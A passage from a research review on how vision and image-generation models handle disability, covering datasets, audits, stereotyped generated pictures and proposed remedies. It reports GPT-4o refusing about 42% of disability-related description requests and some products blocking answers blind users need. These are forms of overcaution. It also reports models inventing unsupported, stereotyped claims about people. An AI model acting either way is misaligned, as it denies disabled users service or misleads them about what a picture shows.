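Ordinary street datasets make such failures hard to notice. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) point out in *PMMA* that widely used datasets such as KITTI and Cityscapes don't distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from those who don't. A detector could therefore miss many wheelchair users and still score well. X-World is an attempt at a direct comparison, using simulated street scenes with wheelchair and cane users. Tevissen (2024) cites it in *Disability Representations* as evidence that standard models detect disabled people less reliably, although simulated streets are simpler than real ones.

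Researchers have also built datasets of real pictures, including one each from indoor spaces, a car park (PMMA), a road crossing and the web.

| Dataset | Pictures | Where they come from | Categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobility Aid | 17,079 | Hospitals and other indoor spaces | 5 |
| PMMA | about 28,600 | One car park, on one day | 9 |
| Thermal dataset | 11,196 | One road crossing, in all four seasons | 12, including cars |
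| Wheelchair types | 467 | Photos from the web | 2 |

For PMMA, Liu and colleagues filmed graduate student volunteers with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The volunteers didn't use mobility aids themselves and swapped equipment during each session. The researchers then trained seven detectors, all pretrained on MS-COCO. Average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms, ranged from 55.6% to 73.9% when a box had to overlap the correct one by at least half. It ranged from 27.8% to 49.5% when averaged over this and stricter overlap requirements.

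It is hard to tell from these scores how much danger a pedestrian would be in. They are averages over nine categories, some of which look much alike. A detector loses marks for confusing someone wheeling themselves with someone being pushed, although a car should stop for both. The test was also easy in some ways, because the training and test frames show the same car park on the same day, and one of the three videos supplied frames for both sets. Students who have borrowed a wheelchair for an afternoon probably don't move like people who have used one for years, and few are likely to think of travelling backwards in it.

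Ni, Kühnel and Jiang (2025), in *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*, mounted eight thermal cameras at a crossing. They want the traffic lights to give up to six more seconds of green to people with wheelchairs, crutches, walking sticks or wheeled walkers. People with a white cane would get up to eight more seconds and a louder sound signal. Thermal images protect privacy by hiding most facial features, but they give a detector less detail. The team reports that its detector did better than existing ones.

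Ni and colleagues warn that people with mobility aids are so outnumbered in their pictures that a model may not learn the rare categories well. Still, the proportions are closer to those on a real street than the indoor dataset's are. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2024), the indoor dataset's test pictures show 6,208 pedestrians without mobility aids and 6,832 people who use an aid or push a wheelchair.

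The traffic lights could help only people whose equipment the cameras can recognize. Someone who walks slowly because of a heart condition would get no extra time. A blind person with a guide dog but no cane would apparently count as a "person with dog". The team groups that label with people carrying luggage, so the louder signal might not turn on.

The newest dataset, from November 2026, is meant to help vehicles identify the type of wheelchair about to board. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 4,362 pictures and tested them on 194 separate web photos, 147 of manual wheelchairs and 47 of powered ones. The best model was right 92.1% of the time. It recognized 94.8% of the manual chairs and 83.7% of the powered ones, or about eight errors on each type. All four models did worse on powered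 chairs. If these were also scarce in the training pictures, that could be the reason.

The weakest of the four used SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, unchanged except for a small layer added on top. Its accuracy was 75.6%, about the same as labelling every chair "manual" (75.8%). But it correctly identified 61% of the powered chairs, so it had learned something about the difference.

The best model's accuracy rose to 98.0% when it gave predictions only for the 70% of photos it was most confident about. Strong artificial blur lowered its F1 score, averaged over the two types of chair, from 0.89 to 0.76. Blurring the photos after shrinking them to the model's input size lowered the score to 0.60.

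Ahmed and colleagues rejected 116 candidate pictures because they showed children, so the test provides no evidence about children's wheelchairs. They also removed 75 PMMA pictures because their annotators considered the chairs powered, whereas PMMA describes that category as "self-propelled". PMMA's makers may have meant only that nobody was pushing. Such differences in labelling make it harder to combine small datasets.

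Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, relay a warning that software that analyses faces or bodies may fail on people with different facial features or posture, but they give no error rates for it. Pose estimation, which locates a person's joints in a picture, could go wrong if a model has learned mostly from standing people and a wheelchair hides part of the legs. A fair test would compare results for wheelchair users with results for people sitting on ordinary chairs, because sitting also hides joints. For face analysis, researchers would need to report results for people with scars or a cleft lip, for example, separately from results for everyone else.

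### What models add when a prompt mentions a disability

Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, tested how a model's descriptions of people change when the prompt says that the person may be disabled. They used 200 realistic computer-generated pictures of people at work or in everyday activities. For each picture, they first asked the model to describe the person, then asked nine more times, each time adding that the person might have a certain kind of disability, such as one affecting hearing, mobility or mental health.

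Each of the 15 models wrote 2,000 descriptions. A separate language model compared each description written after a prompt that mentioned disability with the neutral description of the same picture, giving 1,800 pairs per model. It flagged claims that the picture didn't support, stereotypes, and refusals to describe the person fully. In the paper's example, a person works at a computer in a calm, tidy office. When the prompt mentions mental health, the model describes the person as withdrawn and tense, and the lighting as a sign of emotional strain.

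| Model | Unsupported claims | Stereotypes | Full or partial refusals | Unsupported claims after a stricter prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 31.9% |
| Pixtral 12B | 76.3% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 0.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 44.3% | 3.1% | 9.1% | 6.2% |

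Speculation was much more common than open stereotyping. GPT-4o's rate was low partly because it often refused to give a description, but even among the descriptions it did give, only about 5% contained unsupported claims. An assistant that won't describe someone because they may be disabled also provides worse service.

Models added unsupported claims in 73% of pairs for sensory and cognitive disabilities, 59% for hearing and 40% for vision. The rate for developmental disabilities was 23%, but models also refused more often for this group. They speculated most about white men and least about Black women.

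The wording of the prompt probably caused much of the speculation. The models were asked for a description "considering they may have" the disability, which is hard to give without mentioning something the picture doesn't show. When Panda and colleagues used a prompt designed to prevent these errors, the rate fell below 12% for every model except Gemma. The models could evidently describe the same pictures factually without new training data.

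The language model that judged the descriptions had no access to the pictures, so it measured how much one text differed from another, not whether either was accurate. Annotators with experience of disability mostly agreed with its judgements, but they sometimes identified stereotypes that it had not. The paper also reports that descriptions became longer, but its printed formula counts cases where a score falls. For length, that would mean shorter descriptions, so this result needs clarifying.

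Panda and colleagues suspect that associations learned from language override what is in the picture, but they didn't test this. Each picture stayed the same while the description changed, so the change in results can't be due to the model failing to recognize a wheelchair or a cane. The associations could come from books, web pages or picture captions, and the audit can't separate these sources.

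The test mentioned disability only in the prompt, and the team leaves pictures with visible assistive equipment to future work. But an assistant is probably more likely to receive a photo of someone in a wheelchair than a photo with a note saying that the person may have a disability. The team also trained two small models to prefer neutral descriptions over flagged ones, which reduced unsupported claims further. It is unclear whether a model trained this way would still mention a clearly visible wheelchair.

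### What people want a description to mention

For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users about describing race, gender and disability. All were also people of colour, Indigenous, non-binary or transgender, and others often misidentify people in these groups. Of the 21 who regularly added descriptions to photos they posted, 17 mentioned canes, guide dogs or other access technology.

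The interviewees wanted descriptions of themselves to use their own words. When a describer doesn't know the person, 24 of the 25 preferred visible details to identity labels. For disability, that means mentioning a white cane instead of saying the person is blind. Two people objected that a sighted describer who has made an assumption should share it, because leaving it out withholds information from blind readers.

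How much an image description should say about a person depends on the audience. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a photo of "Leila", whose name may be enough for friends, while strangers may need to know about her clothes, hair and cane. Nineteen interviewees wanted to know about people's appearance when identity was the topic of conversation. Some also wanted to know who appears in the media. One person liked learning that disabled people were shown doing all sorts of things, and said, "It's just satisfying to see that somebody is also having a good life." Others worried that mentioning disability in every description would give it too much weight.

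They were more divided about AI descriptions of appearance. Six supported releasing them, nine thought it was too early, and ten doubted that they were appropriate at all. Nearly everyone (24) wanted people to control how AI describes them and whether it analyses their photos.

The interviewees' preference for visible details fits the audit's standard of avoiding claims that the picture doesn't support. But a model that follows their advice could still leave out a cane because it fails to recognize it. CLIP did much worse at recognizing assistive equipment than everyday objects.

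Interviewees said more about race and gender than about disability, and few described others misrepresenting their disability. The interviews also took place before assistants could write detailed descriptions. Sighted wheelchair users or deaf people might have different preferences about how strangers' software describes them.

### Wheelchairs, age and mood in generated pictures

Tevissen asked four image generators for pictures of "a disabled man" and "a disabled woman". He made 2,000 pictures per prompt with SDXL Turbo, a small open model, and 50 per prompt with each of the other three. People then labelled what the pictures showed.

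| Generator | In a wheelchair (man / woman) | Looks over 40 (man / woman) | Looks sad (man / woman) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL Turbo | 99.9% / 99.9% | 98.7% / 61.5% | 52.3% / 9.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 98% / 98% | 92% / 72% | 62% / 40% |
| Midjourney v6 | 100% / 100% | 70% / 54% | 78% / 78% |
| DALL-E 3 | 98% / 100% | 16% / 16% | 0% / 0% |

The wheelchair result is very clear, and it can't be another model's mistake because people labelled the images. The figures for age and mood are harder to interpret because Tevissen didn't have people label pictures of men and women generated without the word "disabled". Some of the apparent age and sadness might be the generators' usual style. DALL-E 3 avoided sad faces but often showed disabled people as exaggeratedly strong, which Tevissen doubts is much of an improvement.

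Disabled people raised similar objections in focus groups that Mack, Qadri and colleagues (2024) held for *They only care to show us the wheelchair*. As Tian and colleagues summarise the study, people in the generated pictures were often in wheelchairs, sad or lonely, and equipment was sometimes more prominent than its user. The pictures also lacked variety in age, gender and race. Participants' judgements are better evidence of what people find demeaning than any automatic score, but focus groups can't measure how often a generator produces such pictures.

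Tian and colleagues (February 2026) examined which disability image generators depict by default. They had SDXL and DALL-E 3 each generate 100 pictures of "a person with a disability" and 100 each of a blind person, a deaf person and a person with a mobility impairment. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the general pictures were to those of each specific group.

| Compared with the general pictures | SDXL | DALL-E 3 |
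| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobility impairment | 0.901 | 0.844 |
| Deaf | 0.823 | 0.794 |
| Blind | 0.808 | 0.800 |

To express how far a generator leans towards one group, they subtracted the average similarity to the other two. For mobility impairment in SDXL:

Δ = 0.901 − (0.823 + 0.808) / 2 ≈ 0.086

The result for DALL-E 3 is 0.047, a weaker lean in the same direction. CLIP also responds to colours and backgrounds, so part of the similarity may be unrelated to disability. Based on Tevissen's labels, wheelchairs probably account for much of the similarity.

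The same researchers generated pictures of people with depression, anxiety disorders and bipolar disorder. Software rated the overall mood as negative in 99% of SDXL's pictures and 88% of DALL-E 3's. But when three people compared pairs of pictures, they chose DALL-E 3's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. Tian and colleagues think the software did not account for dark rooms and isolated figures when a face showed no obvious emotion. The three raters were not selected for having a disability, and only one of them individually showed a statistically significant preference.

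Tian and colleagues also suggest that DALL-E 3's stronger safeguards may have widened the gap between mental disorders and other disabilities, but in their own results the gap was smaller for DALL-E 3 than for SDXL. The automatic method rated 34% of SDXL's pictures of physical and sensory disabilities as negative, 65 percentage points fewer than its pictures of mental disorders. For DALL-E 3, the gap was 25 points. Human raters also chose the mental disorder picture as more negative somewhat less often for DALL-E 3 (41 of 48 comparisons) than for SDXL (46 of 48). However, the two generators differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of safeguards.

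### INCLUDE-BENCH and its measurements

The largest study is INCLUDE-BENCH, which Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) presented in July in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*. Its prompts describe eight kinds of person: one with no stated disability, and others who are "disabled", "impaired", blind, deaf, deafblind, mute or mobility impaired. Each description is used once by itself and once with each of 12 words for age, gender or race, 12 places and 19 activities, which makes 44 prompts per description and 352 in all. Each of 17 generators made 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 119,680.

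The researchers cropped each picture to the largest person in it and had software sort the results into ten clusters of similar pictures. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, captioned the pictures, and the researchers looked for common words in each cluster's captions. "Wheelchair" was common in two clusters, which together hold 22.5% of all pictures. Since each kind of person makes up an eighth (12.5%) of the pictures, the published shares reveal how many pictures of mobility-impaired people ended up there:

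(12.1% × 47% + 10.4% × 43%) / 12.5% ≈ 81%

The same calculation gives 73% for the word "disabled" but only 15% for "impaired". About 35% of the pictures of blind people fell into a cluster whose captions often mention blindfolds. These percentages are estimates of how often wheelchairs and blindfolds appear, because some pictures in a cluster may not show the object and some pictures in other clusters may.

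Qwen3-VL also estimated age, gender and race. Older white women were 19.6 times as common in pictures of mobility-impaired people as in pictures with no stated disability, and 11.4 times as common in pictures of "disabled" people. Disability becomes more common with age, so some difference is realistic. The ratio can also be large because a group is very rare in the comparison pictures. Women appeared more often in domestic scenes and men in public ones, but clusters with many non-disabled people showed a similar split, so it isn't specific to disability.

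For variety, Lichtenberg and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set effectively contains:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the pictures, divided by the number of pictures. Twenty identical pictures score 1, and 20 completely dissimilar ones score 20. The two wheelchair clusters scored 1.96, the lowest of the ten, and the others scored between 2.05 and 2.86. The cluster that scored 2.05 mostly shows young men studying or working, so at least one other kind of picture is almost as repetitive as the wheelchair pictures.

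CLIP calculated these similarities, and several other results depend on it too.

| Finding | Main measuring tool | Support from people's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Disabled" usually produces a wheelchair | Clusters and Qwen3-VL captions | Yes, from Tevissen |
| Blind people often wear blindfolds | Clusters and Qwen3-VL captions | None |
| Disabled people look older | Qwen3-VL | Partly, from Tevissen |
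| Disabled people look less varied | CLIP | None |
| Stereotyped pictures match the prompt better | CLIP | None |
| Disabled people seem less warm and competent | CLIP | None |

The researchers repeated the variety measurement with DINO, a model that learns from pictures without captions, but based their main results on CLIP. They measured warmth and competence by testing whether CLIP placed a picture closer to words such as "friendly" and "confident" or to words such as "cold" and "lazy". Pictures of mobility-impaired and "disabled" people scored lowest on both. These scores may reflect CLIP's associations more than what the pictures show, because if CLIP associates wheelchairs with unflattering words, even a picture of a confident, smiling wheelchair user could get a low score.

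The finding that stereotyped pictures match their prompts better has the same weakness. CLIP gave wheelchair pictures the highest scores for matching the text, but that may only be because it recognizes wheelchairs easily. Tests found that CLIP recognizes other disability objects poorly, so it might score a realistic picture of a blind person with a cane lower than one with an obvious blindfold. Those tests didn't include wheelchairs, which CLIP may recognize better.

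Lichtenberg and colleagues acknowledge that all the models they used for measurement have biases and that no disabled people checked the results. Even a small sample of pictures labelled by disabled people would help show which of the CLIP results are real.

### From training pictures to generated ones

All three measurement studies looked at what generators produce, and none counted what was in the training pictures. Tian and colleagues attribute the wheelchair default to biases in the training data, which is a plausible inference. Researchers could check it for models trained on LAION, including versions of Stable Diffusion, because LAION's captions and web addresses are public. They could collect pictures whose captions mention a disabled person and count how many show a wheelchair. A generator that shows wheelchairs 99.9% of the time would be exaggerating a pattern in its data if 70%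 of those pictures had one, and reproducing the pattern if almost all did.

A little evidence suggests that image generators exaggerate the share of manual wheelchairs in their training data. In the web photos that Ahmed and colleagues selected, 76% of the chairs were manual, whereas between 94% and 100% of Tevissen's generated pictures showed a manual chair. But Ahmed and colleagues didn't take a random sample of the web, so the share of manual chairs in training data could be higher or lower than 76%.

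The prompt itself may also lead image generators to show disabled people in wheelchairs by default. A generator learns to make pictures that match their text, and a wheelchair visibly fits the word "disabled", while a photo of someone with diabetes or dyslexia usually looks like a photo of anyone else. This could happen even if the training data contained many disabled people without wheelchairs, particularly if their captions never mentioned disability. Lichtenberg and colleagues cite figures showing that 28.7% of US adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment. Most disabled adults would therefore not use a wheelchair even if everyone with a mobility impairment did.

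Developers' choices after training also affect how models depict disabled people. DALL-E 3 refines users' prompts before generating an image, and Tevissen suspects that hidden additions explain why the people it depicts look younger and happier. If so, developers changed the age and mood of disabled people without necessarily changing the training images, but nearly all of them still appear in wheelchairs.

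DALL-E 2 never produced a valid guide cane. Captions in web-crawled datasets rarely mention guide canes, so training on more pictures of them might well help. Generators already produce plenty of wheelchairs, and show them by default when prompted for "a disabled person". More pictures of wheelchair users could add variety to the people shown, but would do little to make generators respond to that prompt with disabled people who don't use wheelchairs.

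## Remedies that have been tried, and the case that better data is not enough

A model trained on too few pictures of guide canes can be retrained on more of them, but retraining a large model is expensive. Massiceti and colleagues tested a cheaper remedy, which gives CLIP only a few example pictures of each object.

### Learning an object from five pictures

For each object, CLIP's vision encoder turns five example pictures into five vectors, *v*₁ to *v*₅. Their average is the object's prototype:

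*c* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄ + *v*₅) / 5

To name the object in a new picture, the program computes that picture's vector and picks the object with the closest prototype. The program doesn't change CLIP or use its text encoder, so a misspelt or unfamiliar name can't cause an error.

The rest of the test followed the earlier comparison of disability objects with everyday ones in ORBIT, with 20 candidates per task. The researchers also tried two published methods that give CLIP GPT-4's descriptions of the objects instead of just their names. The table includes the better of the two.

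| Scene | What CLIP gets | Disability objects | Everyday objects | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Names | 41.8% | 58.9% | 17.1 |
| Clean | Descriptions | 50.1% | 57.0% | 6.9 |
| Clean | Five pictures | 86.2% | 88.3% | 2.1 |
| Cluttered | Names | 25.8% | 50.9% | 25.1 |
| Cluttered | Descriptions | 34.2% | 49.4% | 15.2 |
| Cluttered | Five pictures | 54.5% | 69.1% | 14.6 |

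Five pictures nearly closed the gap in clean scenes. CLIP's vision encoder can evidently distinguish a Braille note-taker from a mug. Many of its errors on these objects must therefore come from matching them to their names.

In cluttered images, descriptions narrowed the accuracy gap between disability objects and everyday objects almost as much as pictures did, but with descriptions CLIP still misidentified about two thirds of the disability objects. Pictures raised accuracy on disability objects by 29 points, but the gap stayed wide because they also raised accuracy on everyday objects by 18 points. A blind person looking for a cane would much prefer the pictures, even though the gap is about the same size with either method.

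Using 10, 20 or 40 examples instead of five brought no significant further improvement, and the gap in cluttered scenes stayed at 14 to 15 points. This may be because the vector represents the whole picture, including everything else on the table.

These figures are averages over 25 variants of CLIP, and the gap varied widely among them. With example pictures, the gap for the eight variants trained on fewer than 100 million image-text pairs was nine to ten times as large as for those trained on a billion or more, and three to four times as large as for those in between. If the same ratios hold in clutter, an average of 14.6 points would mean a gap of about 3 or 4 points for the variants with the most training data. For the models developers are likely to use, the method would then work much better than the average suggests.

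The test provides little evidence about canes in general, though. Each object in ORBIT belongs to a particular person, so the examples mostly showed the same cane that CLIP then had to find. Massiceti and colleagues point out that the examples could come from the model's developer, the app's developer or the user. Examples from a developer would save users the work, but they would show other people's canes.

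### Helping people take better pictures

Some apps try to improve the picture before it reaches a model, using sounds or vibrations to help the user aim the phone. In one laboratory trial, cited by Hong and colleagues in their study of the MYCam app, nine blind people using such live guidance took an average of 10.3 seconds per photo. In an earlier study without guidance, blind participants took 2.2 seconds. The studies differed in other ways, but at these speeds, 30 training photos would take about five minutes with guidance and about one minute without.

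Outside the laboratory, many people surveyed by Garg and colleagues found Seeing AI's beeps frustrating. One called searching for a barcode "a game of hot and cold". Respondents rated Be My AI higher than Seeing AI for help in detecting blur (2.92 versus 2.27 out of 4) and a hand in the way (2.26 versus 1.81).

Mandal and colleagues built a prototype that warns users about flaws in their photos. It rates a photo from "bad" to "excellent". If the user asks for more detail, it lists the three main problems and how severe each one is, based on the predicted share of sighted raters who would notice it. It can also give a problem's location in the picture. It suggests fixes such as holding the phone steady or turning on a light.

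The model behind it predicts overall quality well. Its scores had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings, close to the 0.93 between ratings from two halves of the group. It did less well at judging excess light (0.60) and graininess (0.53). A version small enough for phones lost about 9% of the model's performance, and students turned it into a working app with spoken feedback.

The researchers did not report a trial with blind users, and they write that such a system will need extensive testing with them. For blur, the prototype suggests moving the phone away from the object, which may fix the focus but also makes small print smaller. It also ignores framing, so it could rate a sharp photo of the wrong side of a tin "excellent".

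MYCam lets blind people check the photos they use to train an object recognizer. After each photo, it reports whether the object is cut off or too small, whether the photo is blurred, and whether a hand is visible. After 30 photos, it reports how much the object's size, visible side and background vary, since a recognizer benefits from varied examples. The user can then accept the set or retake all 30.

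Hong and colleagues tested the app with 12 blind people, who trained it at home on packets of Fritos, Cheetos and Lay's. The share of photos that cut off part of the packet fell from about 56% at the start to 37% by the end, but the change across the three sets of photos was not statistically significant. The increases in the variety of backgrounds and visible sides were significant. Everyone in the study heard the reports, so practice, rather than the reports, could explain some of the improvement.

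Five participants retook at least one set of photos. Four of their recognizers then did better on the pooled test photos of all 12 participants, and three did better on photos from an earlier study. Overall, recognizers were right on 65% of their owner's test photos and 51% of the pooled ones; guessing would get 33%. The figures for individuals are rough because some people took only a few test photos.

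Ten of the 12 participants found the reports useful, but the reports were often wrong. Their correlation with a researcher's labels ranged from 0.23 to 0.57, and one man lost confidence in the app when it reported a hand that he knew wasn't there. Listening to the reports also slowed participants, who needed 144 seconds for 30 photos, compared with 65 seconds in the study without feedback. Seven called the process tedious. One woman remained neutral about her recognizer even though it had made no mistakes, because it took "so much work to get that small amount of performance".

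### Who should do the work

Tang and colleagues object that research on photo-taking skills puts the onus on blind people to adapt to models built around sighted people's pictures. They have a similar concern about personalization, which usually requires users to supply the training data. Personalization can improve a model, they argue, but relying on it too much shifts responsibility onto disabled people and distracts from more fundamental changes.

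This shift appears in the MYCam study, where one participant's recognizer was right only 40% of the time and failed on the Fritos. She was still satisfied with it, and said of the failure, "that was probably my fault." But the packets were shiny, soft and similar in colour, which makes them hard to recognize whoever takes the photos.

Some people can't do the extra work. Respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues described having to control their breathing to avoid blur, or lacking the dexterity to hold the camera at the right angle. Garg and colleagues conclude that technical improvements should come "first and foremost", but also recommend better guidance, which many respondents wanted.

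The case for guiding users to take better photos is strongest when the picture lacks information that any model would need. A better model might identify some of the products that Garg and colleagues couldn't, but if the label faces away from the camera, the only correct answer is that the photo doesn't show it. The user then needs to know which way to turn the product. Guidance is harder to justify for a rotated photo, because software could turn it upright.

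Mandal and colleagues also propose an option that requires less effort from the user. The phone records a short video around the moment the user presses the button, and software picks a frame. Their version, which they demonstrated on an ORBIT video, picks the frame that looks best. For a medicine box, the frame with the most readable text would be more useful.

### Changing the model instead

Garg and colleagues suggest training models on flawed pictures as well as clear ones. They would make progressively blurrier or more badly framed copies of clear product photos, label each with the correct product name, and train the model to give the same answer for all of them. They would choose the flaws each model handles badly, using rotated pictures for Molmo and blurred ones for Llama, and test the results on real photos taken by blind people.

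The general approach has had mixed results. Garg and colleagues cite earlier research that found modest gains from it. In Bafghi and Gurari's comparison, such techniques helped one family of models with flawed photos but made another worse. Molmo, whose training included overlapping crops of pictures, still did badly when blind people's photos cut off part of a product.

Massiceti and colleagues propose adapting the few-shot method to a user's habits. If someone often takes blurred photos, the app could blur their example pictures before averaging them. The prototype would then lie closer to the vectors of the photos this person takes. They did not test the idea. The app would have to track how each user takes photos, which some people might not want.

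Another proposal is to have software fill in the missing part of a badly framed photo in several ways before the model captions each version. This could add a brand that was never in the photo. Given the Sprite Zero box with only "Zero" showing, the software could well add "Pepsi", and the model would then correctly read the added word. Making several versions helps only if they differ, because the app could then use disagreement between the captions as a sign that the brand is a guess.

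Garg and colleagues also want to change what training rewards. Many vision-language models learn by minimizing a score called cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*wᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of words or word fragments in the correct caption, and *p*(*wᵢ*) is the probability the model gives to each one. Every word has the same weight, so "Diet" in "a can of Diet Coke on a table" counts no more than "table", even though only "Diet" matters to someone with diabetes. A score based on whether the product, brand and variety are right would give more weight to the details users need, but this too is only a proposal.

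When a model can't identify something, it should abstain. MYCam does this by answering "Don't know" if its highest confidence is below 0.4 or if its entropy, a measure of how evenly its confidence is spread, is above 2.0:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

If the model could choose only among the three snacks, however, its highest confidence couldn't fall below 0.33, and the entropy couldn't exceed ln 3, about 1.1 (1.6 in bits). The entropy rule could then never apply, and the confidence rule would apply only when the model was close to guessing at random. Hong and colleagues chose the thresholds to separate the snacks from other things, such as pens and keys, so the thresholds may do little to stop the app from confusing one snack with another.

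The simplest method for vision-language models is to tell them to abstain when unsure. Garg and colleagues cite a test with questions about similarly poor pictures, where the best such prompt reached an accuracy of only 0.78. In the ORBIT retest by Karamolegkou and colleagues, allowing models to abstain also led some to decline questions they could have answered. Abstaining worked better in Ahmed and colleagues' test of wheelchair types, but that test involved choosing between two labels, which is much simpler than writing a caption.

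A caption can also be partly right. Garg and colleagues therefore propose partial abstention, in which the model leaves out only the uncertain details. For example, it could generate several captions of the Sprite box. If they all described a 12-pack of sugar-free drinks but disagreed on the brand, it would report only the 12-pack of sugar-free drinks. The user would learn something true and know to check the brand. But this fails if the model makes the same mistake in every caption.

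### The Community Library

Other researchers have tried to change who decides what goes into a dataset. Thieme and colleagues worked for three months with three organizations: one in Kenya for people with vision impairments, another in Kenya for people of short stature, and one in the United States for people with dwarfism. Each received funding to build a Community Library of 400 pictures that represent its members well. The libraries are meant to improve image generators, so they wouldn't directly help a blind person identify a tin.

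The team, mostly from Microsoft, chose these groups because an internal review of pictures generated from 662 prompts had found particularly poor results for them. The team also doubted the usual automatic scores, which are often low for realistic pictures of assistive technology and can be high for a picture of a Braille display that looks like a sheet of paper.

One person from each organization led the work three days a week. These leaders started with about ten pictures and explained why each was a good representation, then grouped their ideas into themes and consulted members. The Kenyan group for people with vision impairments held a workshop for 16 people, and the other Kenyan group consulted 57. The leaders then collected the pictures, wrote down why they had chosen each one, and drew boxes around up to five important people or objects.

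The plan was for five themes, each with four sub-themes of about 20 pictures, or about 400 in all, so that no topic would dominate a model's training. This was hard to do. The library on vision impairment ended up with only seven pictures on the digital economy and 13 on farming. The American leader had to represent about 400 types of dwarfism, which would leave one picture for each. Some themes also need more pictures than others, since jobs vary much more than graduation ceremonies.

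Getting consent for group photos and pictures of children was difficult. The Kenyan group for people with vision impairments excluded photos that showed strangers and worked with schools to get guardians' approval. The American leader instead asked adults with dwarfism to donate pictures from their own childhood.

Labelling also went badly at first. The leaders weren't sure what information an AI model needed and drew boxes around things like a wall clock. The boxes became more relevant after the team asked only for people, animals and objects that mattered to the community, but a leader might still label a footstool in one picture and miss it in another.

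The members sometimes disagreed about what good representation was. At the Kenyan workshop, blind people from the city worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes. The project leader later met many blind farmers in the countryside and added farming to the library. The American leader wanted some pictures to show strangers staring at people with dwarfism because it happens, though she wished it didn't.

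The leaders' knowledge was most useful when they rated generated pictures. Each rated about 300, which three generators had made from 100 prompts based on their library. In one, a teacher of short stature stands on a stool at a blackboard. The Kenyan leader rated it as bad, partly because the woman looked like a child in uniform and partly because the stool was unsafe, a problem a crowdworker would probably have missed. Her members use a folding stool with a second step, which is harder to fall off.

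Thieme and colleagues hope to use these ratings to train a model that evaluates generated pictures automatically. But they removed clearly offensive pictures before the rating task to spare the leaders from seeing them, so a model trained only on the remaining pictures would have few examples of the worst failures.

All three leaders were satisfied with their libraries. It is unknown whether the libraries improve an image generator, because the team left that to future work. Four hundred pictures are far too few to train a generator from scratch, but could be enough to adjust an existing one. The project covered only disabilities that are often visible in a picture, so it offers little guidance on representing someone with chronic pain or dyslexia.

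### When an accurate model still does harm

All these remedies assume that disabled people would be better off if models worked better for them. Cynthia Bennett and Os Keyes dispute this. Kamikubo and colleagues summarize their argument using the example of autism diagnosis. A system that diagnoses autism equally well in everyone would be fairer than one that misses women. But it could also strengthen medical institutions' power to decide who counts as autistic and who gets support, and that may not improve autistic people's lives.

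The data can't correct this, because the labels would come from the same institutions. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses learns to repeat their decisions, and adding more autistic women to the data would help only if doctors had diagnosed them.

Better recognition also makes surveillance easier. Kamikubo and colleagues warn that people with distinctive data are especially vulnerable to its misuse. A model that reliably finds white canes can help a blind woman find hers, but an employer could use the same model to search applicants' online photos for disabled people. Ni and colleagues tested thermal cameras at a road crossing. These cameras hide most facial features, but a city that stored the detections of mobility aids would have a record of when disabled people passed.

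More data would not weaken institutions' power or prevent surveillance, and in Treviranus's wheelchair simulation it didn't even make the models safer.

In *Cripping AI*, Tang and colleagues go further and question what developers are trying to build. "Crip" is a slur that some disabled activists have reclaimed. The paper calls on researchers to examine who gets to define disability, treat disabled people's ways of knowing as expertise, and recognize the work they do to make things accessible.

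Navigation is the clearest example of a problem that better data would not solve. Many systems steer blind people along the widest open path to keep them away from obstacles. But blind people often use objects along the way to work out where they are, so an empty path can be harder to follow. Perfectly labelling every bin and lamp post in a dataset would only help such a system avoid more of the objects that blind people use as landmarks. To fix the problem, developers would have to ask blind pedestrians what makes a good route.

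Tang and colleagues make a similar point about descriptions. Developers usually assume each picture has one correct description, which sighted crowdworkers can supply. The deafblind writer John Lee Clark preferred an interpreter with strong personal opinions, because the interpreter's direct descriptions let him judge for himself what was happening in the room. An assistant could offer descriptions from people with different expertise and connect the user to a human helper when needed. Companies also cause some failures that are unrelated to training data by blocking certain answers, such as who is in a photo, even when a blind user has a good reason to ask.

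The paper supports its argument with case studies and doesn't test whether systems designed this way serve blind people better. None of its authors identifies as deaf or blind, though one has lived experience of stuttering. In the case study on stuttering, which has the firmest numbers, people who stutter disagreed with the labels in more than a quarter of the clips they checked from a widely cited dataset of stuttered speech. This evidence comes from sound recordings, but labels that outsiders assign to pictures could have the same problem.

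### People who need an answer now

The most practical reply to these critics is that blind people already depend on image models, even to read medicine labels, and that the models' mistakes have hurt some of them. Waiting for developers and institutions to change would leave blind users with today's errors. When Garg and colleagues asked what developers should know, respondents mostly asked for accuracy, and one wrote, "Please, please be sure your tools are accurate."

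Tang and colleagues don't oppose this. They want developers to prioritize making models work for blind people's information needs, and they praise the product test by Garg and colleagues for basing its labels on what blind people had asked for. The disagreement is smaller than it first appears and depends mostly on who uses the model. The case for better data is strong when a blind man asks his phone which soup he is holding, because he chose the question and benefits from a correct answer. It is much weaker when a clinic or an employer uses a model to make decisions about him.

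Even for medicine, a better image model is only one option. Some respondents had become wary of using AI for anything life-threatening and turned to people or to ScripTalk, a system that reads prescription labels aloud from radio tags. ScripTalk users don't take a photo, so blur and framing don't matter, but someone has to put the tag on the bottle first.
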